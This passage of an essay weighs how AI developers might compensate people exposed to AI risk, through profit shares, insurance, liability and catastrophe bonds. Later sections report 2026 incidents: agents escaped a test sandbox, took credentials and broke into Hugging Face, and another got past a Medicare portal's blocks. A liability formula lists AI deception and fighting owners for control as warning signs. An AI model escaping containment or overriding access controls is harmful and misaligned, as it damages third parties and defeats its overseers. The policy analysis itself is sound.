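Almost everyone imposes some danger on others without paying for it, for example by driving. Nozick discusses the lawyer Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let each other impose ordinary risks of death, because each would gain the freedom to do the same. Nozick replies that paying for each risk would be fairer, though far more cumbersome, and that children who die in accidents never get to use that freedom.

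In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson builds a general rule from such exchanges. Everyone has a right not to be put in danger by other people, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The factory owner lives 40 miles away and the neighbours impose no comparable danger on him, so the profit shares are all they get in exchange. A $1,000 share fails to meet Hansson's condition for a neighbour who has $500,000, because it leaves her worse off than if the plant had never opened. A $2,000 share leaves her better off by the equivalent of about $350, but the system must also be fair, and she could still object to her portion if the owner made millions from the danger.

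Contractualists ask whether anyone affected by a rule could reasonably reject it. They disagree about whether a person's complaint should depend on her prospects beforehand or on how she ends up. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and Social Risk*, defends the first view with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The other gives each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of perfect health and a one-in-1,000 chance of death. Each child has better prospects with the risky vaccine, so on Frick's view no child could reasonably reject it, although about 1,000 of them will die. Reibetanz, in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998), argues that if we know someone will suffer a harm, that person's complaint counts in full even if we don't yet know who it will be. Death gives someone a much stronger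 complaint than a limp does, so Reibetanz's reasoning favours the safe vaccine.

Suppose the factory owner raises his offer to $2,000 each and still provides no cover. The neighbour with $500,000 has no complaint if we judge the offer by people's prospects. But if we judge it by results, a neighbour injured in an explosion does have one, because she has lost $400,000 with no cover, when the alternative would have cost the others only their $2,000. Reibetanz's argument doesn't settle this case, because 49 times out of 50 nobody in the town will be injured. Someone who judges by results has to decide how much weight to give a complaint that will probably never arise, and the same is true of AI disasters that are possible but unlikely.

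Whether we look at the neighbours' prospects or at the worst result, they would all be better off with cover and cash than with shares. The $2,000 shares cost the owner $1,960 per neighbour on average, and for that he could provide cover and still give each neighbour $1,160 in cash. He therefore needs an excuse for offering shares instead, such as that no insurer will sell him cover or that he will have no money until the plant is running. AI developers may have the first excuse, given how insurers are retreating, but it explains only why they offer no cover, not why a share is an adequate substitute.

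### What a share would need

If exposure does create a claim of its own, a share of the gains could meet it, but the arguments above set conditions.

A share counts as compensation only if the firm fixes it in advance. The neighbour must have something of value when the plant opens, such as a promise she can enforce. A donation the owner chooses to make after ten good years is a gift. The Windfall Clause fixes what the firm will pay but gives most people no right to any of it.

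A share of the gains compensates people for AI's risks only if each exposed person holds her own share. Paying one person twice as much doesn't compensate her neighbor, so a high average payment doesn't show that everyone was compensated. Spending a windfall on the most deserving projects may do more good than dividing it equally, but it doesn't compensate the exposed people who receive nothing. Someone whom AI endangers in 2030 may die of a stroke in 2045, before a windfall arrives in 2060. She then gets nothing for the risk she bore unless she could sell her share or leave it to someone.

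The share also has to be large enough for the person least willing to accept the risk. The neighbour with $500,000 would need about $1,645 if the plant succeeds. A neighbour with $420,000, whom an injury would leave with $20,000, would need about $2,618. If the owner offers people different amounts, they have a reason to exaggerate how much they need, and if he pays everyone the highest amount, most get more than enough. The test is how much would leave a person no worse off, so a neighbour who holds out for $50,000 because she thinks the owner can afford it doesn't count as the least willing.

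Making the payment upfront would change these figures very little. If no insurance were available, the neighbour with $500,000 would need about $1,600 in advance, because $1,600 is almost no help to someone who has lost $400,000. A rule that compensation must match the loss would also exclude the miner's hazard pay. Paying a share late is a defect when people could have used the money to buy insurance or spent it before a disaster. Otherwise, the size of the share matters more than its timing.

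Some people may refuse any sum, as the more cautious curve in the previous section implied for larger risks of death. Sometimes it will be right to go ahead despite one person's refusal because the project would benefit millions, but that person will not have been compensated.

Finally, accepting the share must not cancel anyone's claim for harm. The $1,645 is the price of bearing the danger with no cover. A neighbour who agreed to that price and signed away her right to sue would have little ground for complaint after an explosion, much like Katz's lottery loser. If she signed nothing, she keeps her claim, because the danger was imposed without her consent and her claim shouldn't be taken the same way. A court might fairly deduct what she had already received for the same injury. The public signs nothing under a windfall clause, so people keep their claims for harm.

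A firm that met all these conditions would have compensated people for their exposure, but it would still have to answer the objection that it should never have run the risk. Nozick gives reasons to forbid some actions even when compensation is available, including that they treat people as means, that some injuries can't be compensated, and that the person responsible may owe more than he can pay.

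### A fair return for bearing the danger

The share can also be defended without calling it compensation. In the nineteenth century, American whaling ships paid each crew member a fixed fraction of what the voyage earned. A sailor's fraction did not depend on whether he was injured, and if the ship came home empty there was little or nothing to divide. He was entitled to it because he had carried part of the burden of the voyage. If people who bear the danger of AI are entitled to a share for a similar reason, the payment need not make up for any loss.

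Benefit-sharing fits Bostrom and colleagues' case for the girl in Azerbaijan better than compensation does. A payment made only if things turn out well makes more sense as a share of the proceeds than as a debt for damage. Their phrase "compensation or benefit-sharing" allows either.

One objection is that the sailor rowed the boat while the girl did nothing, and the plant would produce just as many bottles if nobody lived near it. But the owner may have saved money by putting the neighbours in danger. If a safe process would cost him $5 million more, he has used their safety as a free input. After setting aside $800,000 for cover, he is still $4.2 million better off, and if he split that equally with the town, each neighbour would get $2,100. Nozick gives some support to a split like this. He thinks that those who benefit from pollution should pay the people it harms, and he sees no reason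 why all the gains from an exchange should go to one side.

Elsewhere in the book, Nozick argues against a related idea, the legal philosopher Herbert Hart's principle that people who benefit from a joint scheme must do their part in it. He says that if your neighbours take turns broadcasting entertainment over loudspeakers, you don't owe them a day's work just because you enjoyed listening. He objects to imposing a debt on people who never asked for the benefit. An AI developer chose to build the system and keep the profit, so the objection is much weaker in its case.

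On this reading, unlike under the Windfall Clause, a firm that saved more by endangering people would owe more, even if its profit was no higher than a careful rival's. It would be hard to work out how much of a developer's profit came from taking risks, and the firm would have a strong incentive to say that none did. Someone born after the danger had passed would never have faced it, so her claim to a share would need another basis, such as the common stock of human knowledge to which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh appeal.

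The whaler also agreed to join the voyage. A fair return pays people for carrying a burden, but it doesn't give anyone the right to impose that burden on them. It also doesn't pay for injuries. If the plant explodes and there are no profits, an injured neighbour is owed no share of them. She can still claim $400,000 for her injury, but the owner has no money left to pay her.

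## How people value payments for risk in experiments and surveys

The estimate that a neighbour with $500,000 would need about $1,645 to live beside the plant came from a formula for how cautious people are. Real people might accept less, demand more or refuse to name a price. Researchers have studied this by asking people about imaginary insurance policies and cleaning products, selling real rainfall insurance to Indian farmers, and asking Swiss residents about a nuclear waste site. None of these risks resembles a worldwide danger from AI, but some of the payments were unreliable, as a windfall share is, and some of the risks were proposed by someone else.

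### A small chance of not being paid

Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a one-in-200 chance of catching fire each year. The median student would pay at most $700 a year to insure it fully, but only $500 for a policy with a 1 percent chance that the insurer would not pay after a fire.

The fires cost $625 a year on average, so most students would pay more than that for full cover but less for cover with a 1 percent flaw. Other groups reacted similarly. When full car insurance cost $100, 144 students would typically pay $70 for a version with the same flaw. A group of 75 money managers, who deal with risk for a living, would pay $750 for flawed insurance on a foreign investment instead of $1,000 for full insurance.

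Expected utility, the theory behind the broker's worked example, predicts a discount of about 1 percent. Full cover removes a one-in-200 chance of an uninsured fire. The flawed policy leaves a one-in-20,000 chance, so it removes 99 percent of the risk and should be worth about 99 percent as much. Wakker and colleagues checked this with 20 utility curves, some representing extremely cautious people, and the largest discount was 1.4 percent.

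They explain the gap with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, which holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. Under one formula fitted to earlier experiments, people treat a one-in-200 chance as if it were about 5.2 percent and a one-in-20,000 chance as if it were about 1.2 percent. The remaining danger is a hundredth of the original but feels like almost a quarter of it, so the formula predicts a discount of about 23 percent.

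The same formula would cut the value of the windfall share for displaced workers by about half, because the share fails the broker in 29 percent of the cases in which she needs it. Ordinary caution could account for part of that cut, because her losses are much more likely than a house fire and would hurt her more. The formula comes from choices about money, so the result is only a rough guide.

Refunding the premium solves much of the problem in theory, but it may not reassure people. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979 that people found a policy of this kind unattractive, even though expected utility theory implies they should prefer it, at a suitably reduced price, to full cover.

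People value a certain partial payment much more than a full payment that might not come. Wakker and colleagues asked 57 business students at the University of Chicago to price two fire insurance policies. One had a 1 percent chance of paying nothing, and the other was certain to pay 99 percent of any claim. The median student valued the first at half the price of full cover and the second at 95 percent of it. If people think about AI payouts in the same way, they would prefer that a developer set aside a modest sum that is sure to reach victims rather than promise a large one that may never be paid.

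All of these questions were hypothetical. Wakker and colleagues argue that researchers learn more from hypothetical questions about large sums than from real experiments with tiny ones. They also point out that nearly every real insurance policy has some chance of not paying, since insurers exclude wars and can go bankrupt. Buyers rarely object because sellers rarely mention this chance. People may overlook the same risk in a windfall share. "A share of the benefits of AI" sounds like a promise, and people might value it much less once somebody lists the outcomes in which it pays nothing.

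### Farmers and the rain gauge

Farmers in the Indian states of Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat faced a similar choice with their own money in trials of rainfall insurance, described in *Barriers to Household Risk Management* (Cole, Giné and colleagues, 2013). In Mahbubnagar district, for example, a policy for the first part of the 2006 monsoon cost 80 rupees. It paid 10 rupees for each millimetre that rainfall at a nearby gauge fell short of 70 millimetres, and 1,000 rupees if the total was below 10 millimetres.

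In Andhra Pradesh the researchers chose 700 of 1,047 landowning households at random for a visit from an insurance educator and varied what happened during the visit. In Gujarat they varied the price and the sales message. About a quarter of the households they approached bought insurance, nearly all of them just one policy, which was too little to protect a season's income. Almost nobody else in the same villages bought any.

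Price was part of the reason. On average the policies paid back 46 percent of what they cost, compared with 65 to 75 percent for ordinary American insurance. Cole and colleagues estimate that matching the American ratio would raise demand by 36 to 66 percent, which would still leave most households uninsured. Fewer than half of the households offered the largest discounts bought a policy, even though they could expect to get back about 170 rupees for every 100 they spent.

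Clarke's theory of index insurance explains why a cautious farmer might refuse an expensive policy that may not pay out when she has a loss. It is less able to explain why she would refuse a heavily subsidised one, since almost any farmer who believes the index roughly tracks her crop should want a little cover at that price.

Cole and colleagues found two other obstacles:

- **Trust.** Demand was 36 percent higher when a local agent whom the household already knew vouched for the visiting educator.
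- **Cash.** The researchers paid households either 25 or 100 rupees for their time, and the larger sum, which was enough to buy one policy, raised purchases by 140 percent. Some of that may have been gratitude, as they acknowledge, because the money came from the person selling the insurance.

A short lesson on how rainfall in millimetres relates to soil moisture made no significant difference. The wording of the sales pitch didn't either, for example whether households heard that the policy would have paid in two of the past ten years or that it would not have paid in eight.

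The households were also very impatient. When asked what later payment they would accept in place of money today, they valued a rupee a month away at 71 to 75 percent of a rupee now. The question was hypothetical and was asked at the start of the growing season, when cash is short, and some people may have doubted that the later payment would arrive. Still, their answers suggest that a poor household might give up a lot to be paid now, which counts against any share of AI's profits that arrives decades later.

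A windfall share is free, so neither its price nor a shortage of cash would put people off, but distrust still could. A local organisation could vouch for the farmers' insurer, whereas the girl in Azerbaijan would be judging a foreign company's promise about profits that might not exist until she was old.

Cole and colleagues did not vary the distance between farms and gauges, so their trials can't show how much the fear of a missed payout mattered. Mobarak and Rosenzweig (2012), in *Selling Formal Insurance to the Informally Insured*, did vary it. They placed automatic rain gauges in randomly chosen villages, and randomised who was offered insurance and at what price. The 2010 trial covered 4,677 households in 63 villages, according to J-PAL's *Formal Rainfall Insurance for the Informally Insured in India*. The mismatch between gauge and field significantly reduced purchases.

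Farmers minded the mismatch between the rain gauge and their own fields less if they belonged to a sub-caste whose members covered one another's individual losses. If rain falls on the gauge but misses a farmer's field, and his relatives make up his loss, he loses little when the policy doesn't pay. The policy still helps him in a general drought, when his relatives have losses too. This kind of help made no difference to demand in villages with their own gauge, where there was no mismatch to cover. Members of sub-castes that already helped one another after bad rainfall were less likely to buy the insurance.

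Gaps in AI payouts could likewise do more damage in a disaster than in a success. If AI succeeds and a fund for displaced workers overlooks the broker, her family or her government may be rich enough to help. If a payout misses her after a disaster that shuts ports and payment networks across the region, her relatives would probably be in trouble too.

Insurance also led farmers to take more risk. Mobarak and Rosenzweig found that rice farmers who were offered the policy then planted varieties that yielded more but resisted drought less. People with cover for AI disasters might likewise accept more risk from AI. The comparison is limited, though, because the farmers chose their own seed and kept the larger harvest, while the broker would be accepting a danger whose main rewards go to someone else.

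### Refusing at any price

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, tested whether money can make a very small added danger acceptable, as a share of AI's profits is supposed to do. They interviewed about 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina, who already used insecticide or toilet bowl cleaner. Each shopper examined a realistic but fictitious product and learned that it caused two kinds of injury, such as skin poisoning and lung damage from inhaling it, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 bottles.

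The interviewer then described a version that caused one more injury of each kind per 10,000 bottles and asked how big a discount would make it acceptable. The interviewer asked people who would not take it even for free how much they would have to be paid to use it, and most still refused.

| Product and household | Refused at any price | Average payment the others wanted, per bottle | What people would pay to remove the same amount of risk |
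|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide, no young children | 77.2 percent | $2.86 | $0.21 |
| Insecticide, young children | 68.1 percent | $3.19 | $0.37 |
| Toilet bowl cleaner, no young children | 61.5 percent | $5.52 | $0.13 |
| Toilet bowl cleaner, young children | 74.3 percent | $1.28 | $0.20 |

The last column shows what people would pay to have five fewer injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles, divided by five. Under standard theory, people should ask about as much to accept a change in risk this small as they would pay to avoid it. Those who named a price asked for six to more than 40 times as much. That comparison leaves out everyone who refused the extra risk. In pretests with five more injuries of each kind, almost everybody refused.

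Shoppers would also pay more to eliminate a risk than to reduce it by the same amount. Households without young children would pay $1.04 extra for insecticide that cut each risk from 15 to 10 per 10,000, another $0.34 to go from 10 to 5, and another $2.41 to go from 5 to zero. This resembles the Stanford students' dislike of an insurance policy with a 1 percent chance of not paying.

These results suggest that the calculations about risk of death overstate how much risk extra income can offset, because Jones based his curve on what people pay for small reductions in risk. If people had to be paid six times as much to accept a new risk of death as they would pay to avoid one, a doubled income would offset a risk of only about 1.4 percent instead of 7.7 percent. A survey about toilet cleaner can't show that the gap is as wide for risks of death, but it gives a reason to doubt that people would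 accept a risk for the same amount they would pay to avoid it.

However, the shoppers could easily refuse and buy another brand, so "too risky at any price" may have meant only that they saw no reason to bother. Some may also have misjudged how small the increase was, a possibility that Viscusi and colleagues say needs more research. Nobody can switch to a world without AI in the same way. People who had to weigh the risk against everything they would lose by stopping AI might name a price, or they might object more strongly because they had no way out.

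### When an offer of money reduces support

The shoppers were thinking only about their own households, because the interviewers corrected anyone who thought that buying the safer product would also protect others. Residents of a Swiss community considering a nuclear waste site also had to think about other people, because any waste they refused would have to go somewhere else.

*The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) examines Richard Titmuss's 1970 claim, made about blood donation, that paying people undermines their sense of civic duty. Economists such as Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow had assumed instead that a payment would simply add to the effect of generosity. The paper's Swiss surveys supported Titmuss's claim. Of 305 residents, 50.8 percent would accept a nuclear waste site when the question didn't mention money and 24.6 percent when it included compensation,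 according to *Crowding-out* (2013), a Solving for Pattern blog post about the research. In a second survey, of 206 residents, support fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent. The amount offered made no difference.

One explanation is that the offer made accepting the site seem like a sale instead of a duty, and people who would have accepted it for the country's sake didn't want to do it for money. Another is that the offer made people think the site was dangerous, because they wouldn't expect thousands of dollars for accepting a safe one. But if so, larger offers should have put off more people, and the size of the offer made no difference.

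This effect might be weaker for payments from an AI developer, since few people feel a civic duty to let a private company endanger them for profit. But developers who say they are building AI for the good of humanity do appeal to something like duty, and a cash offer might weaken that appeal. The surveys also measured what residents said they would accept. Someone who turns down a payment for agreeing to a site might still want compensation if the government built it anyway, and most people exposed to AI are in a similar position, because it is being built without their agreement.

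### Comparing a windfall share, cover and cash

The farmers, shoppers and Swiss residents never had to choose between a windfall share, catastrophe cover and money now. A study comparing them would need to offer options with the same average cost, as in the broker's worked example. Respondents could choose between $5,000 today, $5,880 if AI succeeds, $20,000 if AI takes their job and $50,000 if an AI disaster leaves them alive but ruined. At the odds in that example, each offer costs $5,000 on average.

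The researchers would have to tell people those odds, or ask for their own estimates, because someone who chooses cover may be unusually cautious or may just think a disaster is likely. They would also need to vary the description, perhaps by telling everyone that they would receive "a share of the gains from AI" and telling half of them that they would get nothing if the developer went bankrupt. The Stanford results suggest that this half would value the share much less. People's tendency to overweight small probabilities should lead more of them to choose cover, since under the same formula they weigh a 10 percent chance of disaster as if it were about 18 percent. Impatience like that of the Indian households should lead more of them to choose cash.

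A separate question would ask whether people would let the developer go ahead in return for each payment, with "no amount would be enough" among the answers. Some respondents would have to be asked without any mention of money, to show whether offering payment lowers support, as it did in Switzerland. A poll that only asks whether AI companies should share their profits doesn't measure what people would accept in exchange for danger, since people can say yes because they think the companies are too rich.

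The researchers could test part of this with real stakes. They could give each participant $40, run a draw with a 10 percent chance of losing most of it, and let participants choose beforehand between a small certain payment, a larger one if they keep their money and a much larger one if they lose it. They could also let the payer go bankrupt in the same draw that takes the participant's money. An experiment with such small sums would show little about how people value the risk of losing a livelihood, and researchers could only ask hypothetical questions about extinction.

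## Insurance, liability and bonds that pay after a disaster

Business students in Chicago who priced fire insurance much preferred a guaranteed payment that was slightly smaller over a full one that might never come. After an AI disaster, victims can count on payment only if someone still has money and is legally required to pay them. In 2026, AI systems broke into other people's computers several times. Their developers had enough money to pay for the damage, but the victims seem to have received nothing.

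### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with the usual safeguards switched off. It meant to keep them in an isolated test environment, but they got onto the internet, obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud systems and code repositories, and downloaded source code, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. An OpenAI team had noticed in late May that its models were reaching the internet, and the company later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

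Few victims will have a stronger case, because OpenAI had admitted that its models caused the harm and it had the money to pay. A California law, AB 316, also stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

Instead of suing, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. In early August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that the talks were going well. He also said that his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish to fight long lawsuits against the largest AI developers, according to a Russian account of the interview, *Hugging Face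 потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). He wanted the computing power to build better cyber defences, so even if OpenAI agreed, the payment would not be based on Hugging Face's losses.

In September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI. It wants the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, and it seeks no damages. Hugging Face is not a party, and OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

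In June, an OpenAI agent looking up public spending on medicines got past the blocks on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", but the government still set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, which cost money. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and that a malicious software package from one of those tests had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

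None of these reports mentions a payment to a victim. A windfall clause would have paid nothing, because neither developer's profit is close to the clause's lowest threshold.

AI developers do pay when victims can put a price on their loss and share the cost of suing. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books, to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. For harms of this size, a cheap way to bring a claim would help victims more than insurance would.

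### A developer that owes more than it owns

In the Noema article *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. At the usual American value of about $10 million a life, the harm is $10 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay at most a tenth of that. A second million deaths would cost it nothing more, so it would have no financial reason to prevent them.

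The victims would probably get much less than a tenth. Most of a developer's trillion in market value is what investors will pay for its future profits, and a disaster on that scale would destroy those profits. Victims could then claim only against its data centres, chips and cash.

The shortfall also gives a firm less reason to prevent the disaster, as Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. If the disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $10 billion. A safety measure that halved the chance would prevent $50 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $5 billion, so a developer that cared only about money would not spend $8 billion on it.

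That calculation assumes strict liability, under which whoever causes the harm pays for it however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, a firm owes nothing if it took proper care. If courts counted the $8 billion measure as proper care, a developer that took it would avoid the whole $10 billion of expected liability, so the measure would now be worth buying. Shavell found that, in general, negligence gives such firms a stronger incentive to take care. But victims of a careful developer would receive nothing under that rule, so a scheme meant to compensate people needs strict liability or another source of money.

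Firms in this position also have little reason to insure, although their victims most need them to. Full cover at a fair price would cost the developer $100 billion, and $90 billion of that would pay for harm it couldn't have paid for without insurance. In Shavell's model, a firm that doesn't mind risk buys no cover, and neither does a cautious one whose assets are small enough compared with the harm.

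### Arranging the money in advance

Several proposals would make money available from somewhere other than the ruined firm.

| Mechanism | Who holds the money beforehand | What triggers payment | How much it can cover | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory liability insurance | Insurers | A judgment or settlement against the developer | The amount the law requires | Harm above that amount, or that the policy excludes |
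| Industry mutual | An insurer that the developers own together | A member's liability for a disaster | Members' past payments, plus whatever they can still be made to add | A disaster that ruins several members |
| Government backstop | Nobody, unless the government saves the fees | The developer's liability for a disaster | Whatever the government can raise | People whom the law leaves out |
| AI catastrophe bonds | A separate legal entity that holds investors' money | A court award, a measured event or industry-wide losses | Perhaps $350 million to $500 million at first | Harm above that sum or outside the trigger |
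| Extra damages after smaller harms | The developer, until a court orders payment | A small harm linked to a larger danger | What the developer and its insurers can pay | Disasters that come without warning |

None of them pays the broker in Izmir if a successful AI takes her job, because the law doesn't treat that as a wrong.

**Compulsory insurance.** The law already makes drivers buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he loses $1,000 on average. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000, which is half the average harm of $10,000. If his insurer can see how careful he is, reducing the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent lowers his premium by $500, whereas without insurance it would save him only $100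 on average.

When insurers can't see how careful their customers are, insurance instead gives customers less reason to take care, because someone else will pay and the premium leaves them with less to lose. Shavell finds that requiring people to own enough assets may then work better. AI insurers may not yet see their customers' precautions clearly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

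*Foom Liability*, a post on the LessWrong forum, proposes requiring the most ambitious AI labs to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. The writer first thought such a rule would amount to a near-total ban, but came to prefer it to a pause on research. Insurance of $100 billion would cover only 1 percent of the damage from a $10 trillion disaster.

A compulsory insurance law might also require less than it appears to. Shavell explains that these laws usually count a firm's own assets towards the required amount. A developer worth $1 trillion could therefore meet a $100 billion requirement without buying any insurance, but a disaster would destroy most of the assets it had relied on. A rule meant to compensate victims of AI would have to require money from outside the firm.

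Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that governments should require a few major developers to carry catastrophe cover, in a way that encourages them to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Competing insurers sometimes underprice risks to win customers, and a single specialised insurer would have no rivals to undercut. Its members would also have reason to watch each other, since one developer's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. Trout would forbid developers to rely on a pure captive, an insurer owned by the firm it insures, because a captive's money is still the firm's own.

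According to Trout, insurance makes a firm safer only if the insurer prevents more harm than the cover causes by weakening the firm's reason to be careful. The insurer can, for example, inspect the firm, raise its premium or refuse to insure it. Trout expects this to work best for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because the market already punishes sellers to some extent when their products hurt their own buyers.

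American nuclear operators share losses in a similar way. Each buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators have to contribute to a common pool. Together the two layers come to about $16 billion, or about 0.16 percent of the cost of a $10 trillion disaster. After one nuclear accident, the other plants can still earn money to pay into the pool, whereas five AI developers might all lose their customers at once if governments shut down the technology.

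**A government backstop.** Governments end up paying for disasters anyway, because they cannot credibly promise to leave victims or a vital industry without help. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) therefore proposes charging developers for this guarantee, which they already get free. Developers would have to pay the government a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computation, and the government would cover disasters that insurers can't.

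The fee would depend on the danger. If a run had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, a fair fee would be $1 billion, and if the chance were one in 1,000, it would be $10 billion. Nobody has the accident records to tell which is right, so Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. An expert who expects most others to be honest does best by being honest too.

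Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee, and making sure that most respondents are independent. A developer could then be tempted to call its rivals' work dangerous to raise their fees, and Trout partly relies on this temptation.

He criticises the American nuclear scheme for basing fees on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run their plants more carefully. A fee based only on computation would have the same flaw, so the experts would also have to judge each developer's precautions.

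Trout recommends spending the fees on AI safety research, with the government adding more money to projects that many developers support. That might prevent a disaster, but it would leave no reserve for victims, who would depend on taxpayers, as critics of state-backed schemes fear, although developers would already have paid the fees. A government that wanted to keep its promise to pay victims in a ruined economy would do better to save part of the money.

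Catastrophe bonds create a reserve before a disaster happens. Under Reti and Weil's plan, a separate legal entity would hold investors' money in safe assets until a disaster, while the AI developer paid the investors a yearly coupon. The developer's bankruptcy would not empty the reserve, as long as the bond's terms sent the money to victims and not to the developer's other creditors.

Reti and Weil estimate a yearly expected loss of 2 percent of the money invested. They expect investors to want an additional four to six times that because the risk is new and hard to measure, which would make the coupon 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support a reserve of $350 million to $500 million. The market might grow to several billion dollars within years. Dividing $500 million among 100,000 ruined businesses like the broker's would give each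 one $5,000.

The cover would cost five to seven times its expected payout. In the worked example, the broker did better with money upfront even when cover cost only 1.35 times its expected payout. Some of the higher price reflects doubt about the 2 percent figure. If the true figure were 5 percent, the cover would still be expensive, at two to three times its expected payout.

Who is paid, and how soon, depends on the trigger. Paying after a court award is accurate but slow. Paying after a measured event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above some threshold, is fast, but the event may not match the losses, a problem farmers also have with rainfall insurance. A third option is to pay when AI-related losses across the whole industry pass a set level. This avoids arguing over which developer was responsible, but it also weakens each developer's reason to be careful. Reti and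 Weil suggest moving the money into escrow when a measured event occurs and releasing it after a court confirms liability, though the broker would still have to wait for the court.

Investors could also trade the bonds, and the price would give the public a running estimate of the danger. Reti and Weil would add a surcharge to the coupon based on an independent safety index, so careless developers would pay more. They argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the danger would probably be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But buyers might stay away because the trigger was vague, or because they already owned AI shares that would crash in the same disaster. Reti and Weil note that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks.

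### Charging for smaller harms first

If a developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe, a court could charge it earlier, when the same kind of carelessness causes a smaller harm. Weil proposes this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, observing that most of the harm expected from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. He would add punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's own loss, to cases where the smaller harm is connected to the larger risk.

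Suppose a developer releases a system that defrauds some people, and a court finds that releasing it also created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If 8 billion lives are valued at $10 million each, extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so the punitive damages would be one-millionth of that, or $80 billion. Weil would divide them among the fraud victims in proportion to their ordinary damages. A victim with 1 percent of the ordinary damages would receive $800 million. She would receive more if her kind of injury was more closely tied than average to the risk of extinction, so that precautions against one would also reduce the other.

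This gives developers a strong reason to care about risks they could never pay for, but a developer's assets still limit the effect. At a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction, the damages would be $80 trillion, and a developer worth $1 trillion would again be judgment-proof. It could pay in full only for risks below one in 80,000. According to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026), Weil's later framework adds compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. This would raise the limit if insurers offered the coverage.

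Trout has other objections. Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and in the United States doing so might breach the constitutional guarantee of due process. American law generally reserves them for malicious or reckless conduct. Juries would have to estimate how closely a fraud was linked to extinction, and different juries would reach very different figures. A developer might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to do more safety research.

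The proposal also depends on small harms occurring before large ones. Weil concedes that it would work poorly if key decision-makers expected these early harms to be rare.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler rule in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is the name for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, but he wanted a rule that would do a lot of good if the danger were high and cost little if it were low. He expects many near misses for every such disaster, so he would make developers pay more the closer they came:

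D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the damages owed and H is the harm to victims. M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose, and N is how many of eight warning signs helped cause the harm. The signs are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deliberately deceived people, had careless monitors, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole property.

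If lawmakers set M at $10 million and F at 2, a developer whose AI causes an incident with $5 million of damage would owe $15 million if there were no warning signs, $120 million if there were three, and $3.84 billion if there were all eight. With three signs, the developer would owe about $80 million even if the incident did almost no damage.

The Hugging Face break-in might meet three or more of Hanson's conditions, because the software was an agent, it took credentials and source code, and OpenAI had missed early signs. Some of Hanson's critics doubted that anyone could describe a lawsuit over a harm short of extinction, but the break-in shows what such a lawsuit might look like.

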